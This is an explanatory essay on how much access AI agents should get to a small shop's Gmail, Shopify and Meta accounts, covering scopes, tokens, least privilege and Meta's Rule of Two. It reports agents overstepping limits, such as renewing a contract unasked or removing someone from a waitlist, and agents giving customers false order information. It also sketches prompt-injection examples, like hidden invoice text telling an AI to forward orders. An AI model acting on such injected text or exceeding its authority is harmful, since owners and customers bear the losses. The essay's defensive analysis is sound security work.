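# Broad versus least-privilege access for AI agents acting on business accounts

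## What an AI agent on a business account can see and do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a refund command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a person states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another until the task is finished. Businesses now connect agents to their email, online store, social media and advertising accounts. Security specialists and agent developers disagree about how much of those accounts an agent should be able to read and how much it should be able to change.

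Most of this access is new. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened its advertising accounts to outside agents in a test release announced on April 29, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). By July, it was letting any app connect (Meta, 2026). Shopifreaks' *Shopify launches ChatGPT and Claude connector apps* (2026) reported in May that Shopify, which hosts online stores, had released apps that let merchants run a store from inside ChatGPT or Claude. It also cited Shopify's own survey, which found that 83% of merchants already used ChatGPT. Agents can also do more than before. *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, Google's setup guide for Gmail agents, at first listed reading, labeling and drafting. Google has since added sending, replying, forwarding, moving mail to the trash and creating filters.

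For example, the owner of a small online kitchenware shop might run it with a part-time assistant and an AI agent. The agent handles the shop's Gmail inbox, its Shopify back office (orders, customers, products and discounts), and its Facebook, Instagram and advertising accounts at Meta.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner tells the agent that a customer has written about a broken mug, and asks it to refund the mug and let the customer know.

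The model receives this instruction and a list of the tools it can use. Those tools often come through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy between an outside service and an AI application. The server passes requests to the service and translates the answers into a form the application can use. The model first needs to find the email, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. In this case it calls `search_threads` with the customer's name, then `get_thread` to open the conversation. The program that runs the model sends each call to Google's server with an access token, as shown in the sample calls in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. The token is a digital key that lets software act on an account without the owner's password.

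The refund works in much the same way, through Shopify. The agent looks up the order and requests the refund. The sample request in Shopify's *Create a refund for an item in an order* specifies an order, an item in that order and a quantity of one, with the access token in the header. Shopify checks what the token permits before issuing the refund. A refund needs a permission that covers orders, according to Shopify's *refundCreate mutation*. A developer whose token lacked it got the error "Access denied for refundCreate field" and posted it in the forum thread *Can't find marketplace_orders in access scope*. Similarly, a developer who tried to send mail through Gmail with a token that did not allow sending got a 403 error and asked for help in the thread *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes"*.

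If the permission has been granted, Shopify creates the refund and returns its ID and the total refunded. The model reads that result and then calls `reply` to write to the customer. The request may pause here, because Google can ask the user to approve sensitive actions such as sending mail if the connected application supports the prompt and the user's or administrator's policy calls for it. Shopify does not review or approve what connected AI tools do, and it tells merchants to find out before setup whether the tool itself asks for confirmation.

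Shopify checks only whether the token permits the requested operation. It doesn't check whether the mug really broke or whether the owner made the request. It therefore treats any well-formed request the token permits as having the owner's authority, no matter who or what got the agent to send it.

### Tokens, scopes and whose permissions the agent uses

A token's permissions are divided into named units called scopes, such as "read orders" or "send mail". Shopify's *Manage access scopes* explains that an app can use a scope only after someone has approved it on the store. This normally happens once, when the owner connects the agent, and the token then carries the scopes with every request.

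A token of this kind defines what its holder may do but need not identify the holder. In Shopify's *Access tokens*, the access token carries the permissions, while a separate ID token proves which user is logged in and carries none. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, drew the same distinction between authenticating a person (verifying identity) and authorizing one (granting access). It also defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of authorization when someone presents it. An access token works much like that ticket. Google and Meta label it a "Bearer" token in their sample requests, which means that anyone with a copy, including a thief, can use it.

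Tokens also differ in how long they last. A Google access token expires after an hour, but an application can use a second credential, a refresh token, to get new ones. Google suggests this for users who don't want to sign in every hour. Shopify's default tokens, called offline tokens, persist between sessions so that scheduled and background work can run without a user present. These longer-lived credentials let the shop's agent keep working overnight, but anyone who steals one can also keep using the account.

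What an agent can see and do also depends on whose permissions its token carries. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* distinguishes delegated access, in which the agent uses a human user's rights, from autonomous access, in which it uses rights the organization has given to the agent itself. An agent with its own identity is a separate account that can have its own roles, and Microsoft describes such agents sending email from their own mailboxes. Meta's *Get started with Ads CLI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for advertisers, whose command-line tool requires the token of a "system user", an account that represents the business's software and doesn't belong to any employee.

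The ordinary Gmail and Shopify connections give an agent no more access than the person using it has. Shopify also limits the agent to the access that the merchant approved for the app. An employee who cannot edit products therefore cannot give an agent that ability. If a shop assistant connects the agent from a restricted staff account, the agent can do no more than the assistant can, but if the owner connects it, the limit based on the user's permissions adds almost no restriction, because the owner may do everything.

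When an agent borrows the owner's permissions, it also becomes harder to tell from the logs who acted. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability. If the agent uses the owner's permissions, the principal is the owner, and a log might show only that the owner's account issued forty refunds. Some platforms reduce the problem. Microsoft can issue a token that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions, and Shopify offers "online" tokens that attribute actions to a particular staff member. But in security guidance for organizations that deploy agents, Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent is acting as itself, as a user or as a mix of the two. An investigator can then see which tool the agent called and still not know who authorized the call.

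An agent with a separate identity is easier to audit and switch off, but not necessarily safer. In Microsoft's system, a parent record called a blueprint holds the credentials for the agent identities made from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent identity under it.

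### The scopes the shop might grant

Google defines the scopes for Gmail, Shopify defines those for the store, and Meta, which calls them permissions, defines those for the social and advertising accounts. Each company's developer documentation lists what its scopes cover. The table shows some of the scopes relevant to the shop.

| Account | Scope | What the agent can see | What the agent can do |
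|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.readonly` | All messages and settings | Nothing |
| Gmail | `gmail.send` | Nothing | Send mail as the owner |
| Gmail | `gmail.compose` | Drafts | Write drafts and send mail |
| Gmail | `gmail.modify` | All messages | Write, send, label and trash mail, but not delete it permanently |
| Shopify | `read_orders` | Orders from the last 60 days | Nothing |
| Shopify | `write_orders` | Orders from the last 60 days | Change orders and issue refunds |
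| Shopify | `read_customers` | Customer records | Nothing |
| Shopify | `write_products` | Product listings | Change listings and prices |
| Shopify | `write_discounts` | Existing discounts | Create and change discount codes |
| Meta | `pages_manage_posts` | The Page's own posts | Publish, edit and delete Facebook posts |
| Meta | `pages_messaging` | Customers' Messenger conversations | Reply to customers |
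| Meta | `instagram_content_publish` | Nothing further | Publish photos and videos |
| Meta | `ads_read` | Advertising reports | Send records of web events to Facebook |
| Meta | `ads_management` | Ad accounts and their results | Create and run campaigns, and so spend money |
| Meta | `business_management` | The business's assets at Meta | Manage those assets and claim ad accounts |

Scope names can be misleading. `gmail.compose` lets an agent send email as well as draft it, and Meta's `pages_read_user_content` lets an app delete comments as well as read them. On Shopify, every write scope also grants read access, so an agent that can change orders can also see them, whereas Gmail can let an agent send email without letting it read any. Shopify's `read_all_orders` scope removes the 60-day window on orders and, despite its name, also lets an agent that has `write_orders` change older orders.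 None of the scopes in the table can limit an agent to a single order or a sum of money, which makes it harder to grant very little access.

Removing a tool limits what the agent can do through that connection, but limiting what anyone can do with the token requires removing the scope. In the earlier version of Google's guide to its Gmail connection, the agent had no tool for sending mail, but the setup steps asked for `gmail.compose`, which permits sending. An agent confined to the tools provided could only save a message as a draft, while a thief who took the token could have used Gmail directly to send mail in the owner's name.

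Bundled permissions widen an agent's access further. Meta's *Get started* (2026) tells a business that uses its own Meta app and makes a token by hand for the advertising connection to grant seven permissions, including `ads_management`, `catalog_management` and `business_management`. The connection uses them for more than reporting. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) also lists creating and editing campaigns, building product catalogs and running A/B tests. An owner who only wanted a weekly summary of advertising results would grant much more access than that task needs.

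### Least privilege

The standard rule for deciding what to grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage if a program makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, because the program can do only what its privileges allow. Fewer privileges also give powerful programs fewer ways to interfere with each other.

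Saltzer and Schroeder had users and programs in mind, and a conventional program's job is fairly fixed. An app that prints shipping labels will need addresses next month just as it does today, so its developer can list its permissions in advance and an outsider can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for agents, because an agent's job isn't defined until someone types a request. In their example, a programmer asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a project tracker. The least privilege for that task is access to that issue's page and its comment box. If the programmer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs only read access.

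The shop's agent also needs different access for different tasks. To refund the mug, it needs to read one email thread and one order, and issue one refund. To report on how the spring sale went, it needs to read a couple of months of orders and the advertising reports, but it doesn't need to change anything. A token approved at installation has to cover both tasks, so it gives the agent more access than either needs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider computing new permissions for each task, but find a problem with the agent's working memory. Clearing it between tasks is secure but discards context the agent could use, while keeping it means that text from untrusted sources is still present when the system decides what to permit next.

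The 1975 paper also defines a "prescript" as a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, intended to create an opportunity for human judgment. Agent platforms have since adopted this idea. Google's approval prompt before an agent sends mail, for example, is a prescript in this sense. The prompt leaves the agent's permissions unchanged but requires a person's decision when the agent tries to use them.

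### Compromise, spoofing, deception and prompt injection

An agent's access can turn against the business in several ways, and they call for different defenses.

*Compromise* means an outsider gains control of the agent, its token or a tool it relies on. If the shop's Shopify token sits in a file on the assistant's laptop and a thief copies the file, the thief can request refunds without going through the agent, so the agent's judgment can't stop them.

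*Spoofing* means pretending to be someone the agent trusts, such as the owner, a colleague or a supplier. For example, a message that appears to come from the owner's private address might ask the agent to send the customer list.

*Deception* means using false or persuasive content to get an agent to do harm, without taking control of the agent. For example, a customer with a genuine order might write under their own name and send a photo of someone else's broken mug to support a false refund claim.

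*Prompt injection* means placing text in an email, page or file so that an agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a business owner might ask an agent only for the total on a supplier's invoice, but the invoice might contain an instruction in tiny print for any AI system that reads it to forward the month's order confirmations to an outside address. The agent would read that instruction while looking for the total.

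Prompt injection is hard to separate from ordinary work because agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they encounter. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, even though those instructions come from outside. If a supplier writes that orders must now go through a new form, the agent probably should use it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from legitimate instructions by where an instruction came from and how much it changes the task, but they add that current agents lack good ways to establish where an instruction came from.

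The companies that offer these connections acknowledge that the risk is unresolved. Meta (2026) warns that an agent can call anything its granted scopes allow, even when hidden instructions steer it, and advises against giving write access to agents that process untrusted input. In its guide, Google tells users to avoid having an agent process email from unverified sources, but most of a shop's email comes from such sources. An owner who strictly followed either piece of advice could barely use an agent for customer service.

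These cases can overlap, since a spoofed email can carry an injected instruction. It still helps to distinguish them, because an agent that compares the customer's claim with other records may catch a spoofed or deceptive message but cannot stop a thief who bypasses it with a stolen token. The platform's check can't distinguish them, because in each example the request reaches Gmail or Shopify with a valid token, and that token's scopes determine the most harm the request can do.

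### What "broad" can mean

An agent's access can be broad in how many accounts it reaches, how much it can read in them or what it can do there. Arguments about "broad access" often don't distinguish between these. Microsoft's guidance is to limit each separately, by resource (which site or workspace), by data (which collection, at what sensitivity) and by operation (read, write, export, administer).

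How many accounts an agent can reach, how much it can see and what it can change vary independently. Suppose a shop's agent holds `gmail.readonly`, `read_orders`, `read_customers` and `ads_read`. It can see a great deal in the inbox, the store and the advertising account, but it can't change anything apart from reporting web events to Facebook. An agent that holds only `ads_management` reaches a single account and never sees a customer's email, yet it can spend the advertising budget. Someone might call either agent's access broad, but the owner would have different reasons to worry about each.

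Broad read access matters more for an agent than for a person, because the agent may read everything it can open. Cedric Yarish, a co-founder of the advertising software firm AdManage, says in a testimonial published by Meta that an agent found every ad in a 270-ad account in 2.4 seconds. A human assistant with access to ten years of orders will open a handful of them, but an agent can go through far more in one session, whether the owner or somebody else gave it the task.

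Access to one account can also extend what an agent can do with another. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the whole inbox may be able to get into accounts that nobody connected it to. An agent that can read customer records in Shopify and send mail from Gmail can email the customer list to a stranger, which neither permission would allow alone. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for preventing this by letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Microsoft says similarly that an agent's combined access across systems can amount to more than anyone saw when approving each connection separately. An agent's exposure, which security writers also call its blast radius, is everything that someone could read, change, send or spend by misusing it.

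People disagree about how the shop owner should set the agent's access. The agent could have only the access its current task needs. It could have standing access to nearly everything, so that it can draw on as much information about the business as the owner can. Or it could have broad access to read information but only narrow or temporary permission to act.

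## The case for giving agents the least access they need

Most official security advice favors giving an agent as little access as its work allows. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organizations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In July 2026, Microsoft recommended building an agent's roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and separating the roles that read from those that make changes. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells developers in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* to start an agent with no permissions, add only what each task requires and issue credentials that expire after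 15 to 60 minutes.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), compared advanced models to powerful insiders. Anyone with access to important systems can do damage without malice, by making a mistake or falling under an attacker's control. Companies already establish who their insiders are, limit their privileges and log their activity, and Nadella wants them to treat models the same way. He also wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, a proposal that Constantin (2026) highlighted in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

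The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly asked questions rather than given advice. Its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a NIST talk given in November. In a separate NIST consultation on agent security, Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others supported unique identities for agents, scoped permissions and very fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

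The reasons these supporters give matter more than how many of them there are. Microsoft and Okta have a commercial interest, since they sell software for managing identities and permissions. The national agencies don't, but they wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can do far more harm than it would at a kitchenware shop.

### The containment argument

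The main argument for least access runs as follows:

1. The agent reads text that strangers can write.
2. No model reliably tells instructions from data.
3. Some attacks will therefore succeed.
4. Only limits enforced outside the model then bound the harm.

The shop's agent reads text from strangers, because anyone who knows the shop's address can email it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an example in which someone emails an assistant to say that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. Disconnecting the inbox wouldn't solve the problem, since customers also write order notes and comments under Facebook posts. A customer-service agent has to read what customers write, unlike an agent that only drafts product descriptions from the owner's own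 notes.

A model may always be liable to mistake such an email for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this problem, called prompt injection, with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop the older attack by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the owner's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can make the model less likely to obey a stranger by marking the outside text, scanning it for attacks or training the model to give the owner's instructions priority. But David C thinks there is a good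 chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as the database attack.

This explains why there is no guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often a model will fail. A model could become very good at ignoring injected instructions without any built-in separation. Some developers already trust their models and safeguards much more than they used to. In 2026, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic was confident enough in its coding agent's auto mode to make it the default on several plans. Auto mode lets the agent take many actions without asking the user first.

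An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even if the agent rarely fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At 0.1%, it would take about 1,000 attempts to reach the same figure. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that ignores one email will probably ignore a near copy. But attackers can reword their emails or, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, use search and optimization to find text that works. For similar reasons, Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure.

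Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. Willison lists cases involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, ChatGPT and more than a dozen others, mostly from reports by researchers. The list is good evidence that the attacks are possible, but it doesn't show how likely a shop owner is to face one. The vendors usually responded by blocking the route stolen data could take out, rather than relying on the model to recognize the next malicious instruction.

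David C advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If the shop's token lacks `write_orders`, Shopify will reject a refund request no matter how persuasive the email that prompted it. Telling the agent never to refund more than $50 doesn't guarantee that it won't, because the model itself has to apply the rule.

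Other enforceable limits can also contain a hijacked agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that payment systems enforce spending thresholds and that network controls block unapproved destinations. If a separate program capped the shop's refunds at $200 a day, a hijacked agent couldn't refund more than that through the program, even if it had permission to refund every order. The containment argument therefore supports enforceable limits in general. It supports narrow permissions most strongly where a business has few other limits, as the shop does unless its owner adds some.

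The same limits also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved the method. If the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

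### Why acting matters more directly than reading

An agent can issue a false refund, publish an offensive post or waste the advertising budget only if it has permission to make changes, so removing that permission prevents these harms. Reading data doesn't change anything in the store, and in most cases it harms the business only if the information gets out. For example, a hidden instruction might tell an agent that can read the whole store to compile a list of every customer, but the attacker gains nothing from the list if the agent has no way to send anything.

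It's hard to block every path by which data can leave. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click, since the address can contain the stolen information. The shop's agent also has to reply to customers, and any reply could include something it shouldn't. OpenAI adds that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data or stop that data from leaving by another permitted path. Unlike a wrong price, which the owner can correct, a leaked customer address may be impossible to take back.

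The containment argument therefore supports restricting what an agent can read, but how strongly depends on how sensitive the data is and how many ways the agent still has to send it out. The argument is strong when an agent that also answers strangers could read password-reset emails, but it gives little reason to hide last year's sales totals from an agent that can only report to the owner.

David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The customer with the broken mug can see only their own order, and can request a refund but not issue one. An agent reading the customer's email would have the same limits, so it would have to pass the refund request to the owner. An injected instruction could then achieve almost nothing that its author couldn't already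 do, but the owner would lose much of the automation that made the agent useful.

### Limiting combinations of powers

Another way to contain an agent is to limit which powers it holds at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

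Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should add another reliable check. Meta's Rule of Two covers more than Willison's trifecta because it includes changing things as well as sending data. For example, it covers a false refund, which can cost the shop money without revealing any private information.

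Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The table lists Meta's three ways of stopping the attack and shows how each applies to the shop.

| What the developer restricts | How this protects the email assistant | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
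| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam | The agent could work with the owner and assistant but not with new customers |
| Sensitive systems and private data | The assistant works in a test environment, with nothing valuable to steal | The agent could answer general product questions but not look up orders |
| Changes and external communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The agent could read mail and orders, and prepare replies and refunds for approval |

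The number of permissions an agent has is a poor guide to whether it meets the rule. An agent with a dozen read-only scopes could comply, but the single Gmail scope `gmail.modify` is enough to break the rule, because that scope lets an agent read strangers' emails, search private correspondence and send mail.

An agent with only the access it needs may still require supervision under the Rule of Two. To handle the broken mug, the agent needs to read a stranger's email, open a customer's order and issue a refund. Even if its access covered only that email, that order and that refund, it would have all three of Meta's properties. Conversely, an agent that reads no untrusted text could satisfy the rule while holding far more access than its job requires. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also acknowledges that people may approve warnings without reading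 them, and that the rule is difficult to apply to background work, when asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The shop's overnight customer service would be background work of this kind.

### Speed and accountability

Least access also appeals to security specialists because agents work quickly. OpenAI notes that an employee can respond to something unexpected, but works slowly and can ask for help, while conventional software works quickly but usually follows a path its developers set in advance. An agent can improvise at the speed of software. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorized it to enter a new contract.

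The six cyber agencies warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. If the shop's agent misread a supplier's email and changed one price every two seconds, it would reprice a catalog of 1,000 products in about 33 minutes. At the same rate, it could email 5,000 customers in less than three hours, while the owner was asleep. A daily review would find these mistakes only after customers had placed orders or received the messages.

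OpenAI suggests asking what is the most serious result an agent can cause before someone or something else has to make a decision. Narrow permissions make that result less serious by ruling out some actions. A limit of ten price changes an hour would also make it less serious, while still letting the agent correct a listing. The danger from speed is therefore a strong reason for some firm limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should always be a narrower permission.

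Supporters of least access also want to be able to trace each action to whoever took it. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports Nadella's argument that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named human owner and a documented purpose. It also recommends that the agent's logs record the role it used, what it did and on whose behalf.

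Narrow permissions can make an agent's logs more useful. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. If someone hijacks an agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds, the logs will show a series of refused refund requests. If the agent is allowed to issue refunds, the same requests will succeed and may look like ordinary work.

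The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of the second situation. For convenience, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

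Once the shop owner notices a problem, they need to cut off the agent quickly. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If the owner closes the agent's app, the app's Shopify token may still work. If they revoke the token, a task already under way may continue in other accounts. Microsoft says that sharing one credential among several agents makes revocation slower and less complete. Amazon's short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices the theft, although an agent can do a lot in 15 minutes.

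### When the agent has no fixed task

Christodorescu and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty for this position. A general-purpose agent has no fixed job, so the least access it needs is undefined until someone gives it a task. Even then, the request often leaves out a lot.

Suppose the owner tells the agent to deal with the weekend's complaints. One customer might need a refund and another a replacement, while a third complaint might reveal a mistake in a product listing. Nobody knows which permissions the task requires until the agent has read the complaints. By then the agent has taken in text from strangers, and if the system uses that text to choose the permissions, an attacker could write a complaint designed to get the agent permission to issue refunds. The owner could avoid this by granting in advance every permission a complaint might require, but that would be close to broad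 access.

Defenders of least access reply that a system can set permissions for each task. In OpenAI's version, a request creates a task token that records who asked and what the task allows. The system exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. If the work needs more access, the agent pauses and gets it only if a person approves or a policy allows it. The complaints agent could start with permission to read the weekend's emails and the related orders, then ask the owner about each refund. Microsoft similarly recommends giving an agent a minimal basic role and adding temporary permissions that end when the work does.

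This reply works well when the permissions come from the owner's request or a later decision by the owner. It's weaker if a model chooses them after reading the complaints, because the limit then depends on the kind of judgment that containment is meant to avoid relying on. It also requires finer control than some platforms provide. Shopify's scopes can't restrict an agent to one order, so the shop would need another program to check each request before passing it on. If the agent pauses often, people may also switch to other tools. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people toward less well-governed ones.

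The owner can still rule out many permissions without knowing the exact minimum. They can't predict the weekend's complaints, but they can be confident that none will require a new advertising campaign. Amazon recommends setting a ceiling that an agent's permissions can never exceed, whatever a particular task seems to require. The six agencies also recommend separate agents for different functions. If one agent handled complaints and another handled advertising, with separate tokens and no way for the first to instruct the second, a malicious complaint could not affect the advertising budget.

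## The case for giving agents broad access and full context

Using separate agents for complaints and advertising protects the advertising budget, but neither agent can then see the whole business. OpenAI raised this problem in February 2026, when it launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies. It warned that each added agent can become "isolated in what it can see and do", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*. Frontier therefore connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, support tickets and internal apps, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). OpenAI wants agents to see across departments, but doesn't argue for giving them unlimited powers. It compares them to new employees, who need "shared context" as well as "clear permissions and boundaries".

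Andon Labs, a startup that has agents run real businesses to learn how the agents fail, goes further. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform on which agents run a whole company with access to email, a phone, banking and a web browser, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, the company describes safety from "humans in the loop", people who check an agent's decisions, as "a mirage". Like Microsoft and Okta, both companies have a commercial interest in customers connecting more systems.

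The case for broad access combines three claims, about usefulness, honest mistakes and detecting deception. A business could accept one and reject the others.

### Work that crosses accounts

Suppose a customer comments under the kitchenware shop's latest Facebook post that her casserole dish is a week late. The comment shows her name but no order number. The agent searches the inbox for the name and finds a thread in which the assistant promised delivery by last Friday. The order record in Shopify shows that the dish left the shop on time, but the address has no apartment number. In an unread message in the same inbox, the courier explains that the driver couldn't find the apartment and that the depot will send the parcel back on Thursday. The agent can now email the customer to ask for the apartment number, reply under the post that the shop has emailed her, and pass the number to the courier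 before Thursday.

With access to Facebook alone, the agent could only apologize and ask for an order number. With Shopify alone, it would see that the dish had shipped and might tell her to keep waiting. If it had everything except the courier's message, it might send a second dish while the first sat in the depot. Nobody could have listed the necessary records in advance, because nothing in the comment suggests that the address is incomplete.

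A supporter of least access might have the agent ask for each record when it needs it, but this depends on the owner being free to respond. In a business with one owner and a part-time assistant, the request may wait until evening, and the depot's deadline is fixed. However, the example supports some permissions much better than others. The agent has to read the inbox, the order and the comments, and send three short messages, but it doesn't need to change a price or start an advertising campaign.

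Personal agents appeal to users for a similar reason. Fintech Brainfood's *You know that thing we did?* praises an agent called Instinct for remembering "the people and loose threads in your life", while admitting that the agent still breaks. The full title continues "Move it back 90 minutes", a request that an agent can carry out only if it has the user's calendar and recent conversations. If the agent lacks them, the user has to explain which event and people they mean, which can take as much effort as moving the event themselves.

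Keeping that much context carries a risk that makers of such agents acknowledge. Filip Kozera runs Wordware, whose workplace agent, Sauna, builds its memory from live email, chat, meetings and documents. Sacra's *PR System for Persistent AI Agents* quotes an interview with him in which such a memory is compared to a codebase that every incoming email can change without review. If the shop's agent kept a memory of this kind, a stranger's email could affect how it handled other customers weeks later.

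### Fewer honest mistakes

An agent can also harm a business without any attack, because it can't see a record that would have prevented its mistake. If the shop's agent can read the inbox but not the stock levels, it may promise a customer a kettle that sold out that morning. If it can't see the assistant's sent mail, it may refuse a discount the assistant offered the day before. Shopify's 60-day limit on orders can cause the same problem. If a customer bought a dish on November 1 and wrote on January 15 about a cracked lid, the agent would find no order and might tell her she had never bought the dish.

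*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the agent at its Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented that. But Mona's other mistakes look more like failures of judgment than of access. When the staff explained that they had no stove, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

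Agents also make mistakes about things they could have looked up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines run by agents, describes agents giving customers false information about their orders. Sometimes the correct information no longer fitted in the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. At other times the agent didn't use the tool that would have checked its claim. Extra permissions wouldn't have fixed either problem, and an agent that reads more can fill its context window sooner. Broad access therefore prevents an honest mistake only when the agent looks up the right record and uses it.

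### Noticing what doesn't fit

Another argument for broad access is that it helps an agent detect lies. Suppose a supplier's email asks the shop to pay its next invoice into a new bank account. An agent that can see only that email has little to judge except its wording, but one that can search two years of mail and invoices can find that the account number has changed, that the message came from an unfamiliar address and that the shop already paid this month's invoice. An agent with access to order history could also find that a customer reporting a broken mug has reported two others since spring.

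Andon Labs had a version of this problem when it used other models to watch its agents for misbehavior. To save money, it showed those models only short, overlapping runs of messages, and it found that in many cases they couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth. So the company also occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the agents' history. The shop's agent faces a similar difficulty when it has to decide whether to believe a customer.

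Checking an invoice against another record is more useful when a fraudster could not have written that record. A fraudster can send a notice about a new bank account a month before the invoice, and the agent will then find an email that supports the lie. The supplier's past invoices are harder to fake. Even with good records, an agent has to make the comparison without being asked and act on the result, and only tests can show how often agents do so.

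### Project Vend

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs tried giving an agent more information and tools in Project Vend. The agent, Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where staff ordered snacks and more unusual items through Slack, a workplace chat app. In *Project Vend*, Willison lists the tools Claudius had in the first phase: notes, web search, a way to talk to customers and control over prices. Claudius lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost.

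Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company changed far more than the agent's access.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Customer and order records | The agent's own notes | Software that tracks customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| What the shop paid for its stock | Not always visible | Always visible |
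| Research | Web search | Deeper search, and a browser to check prices and delivery |
| Collecting money | No payment links | Payment links, so that customers could pay before the agent ordered |
| Buying stock | Only after checking with a person | Only after checking with a person |
| Instructions | Original version | Revised version, including checks before quoting a price |
| Other agents | None | A "CEO" called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius |

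The second phase went much better. Claudius sourced goods reliably, set prices that usually left a profit, and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

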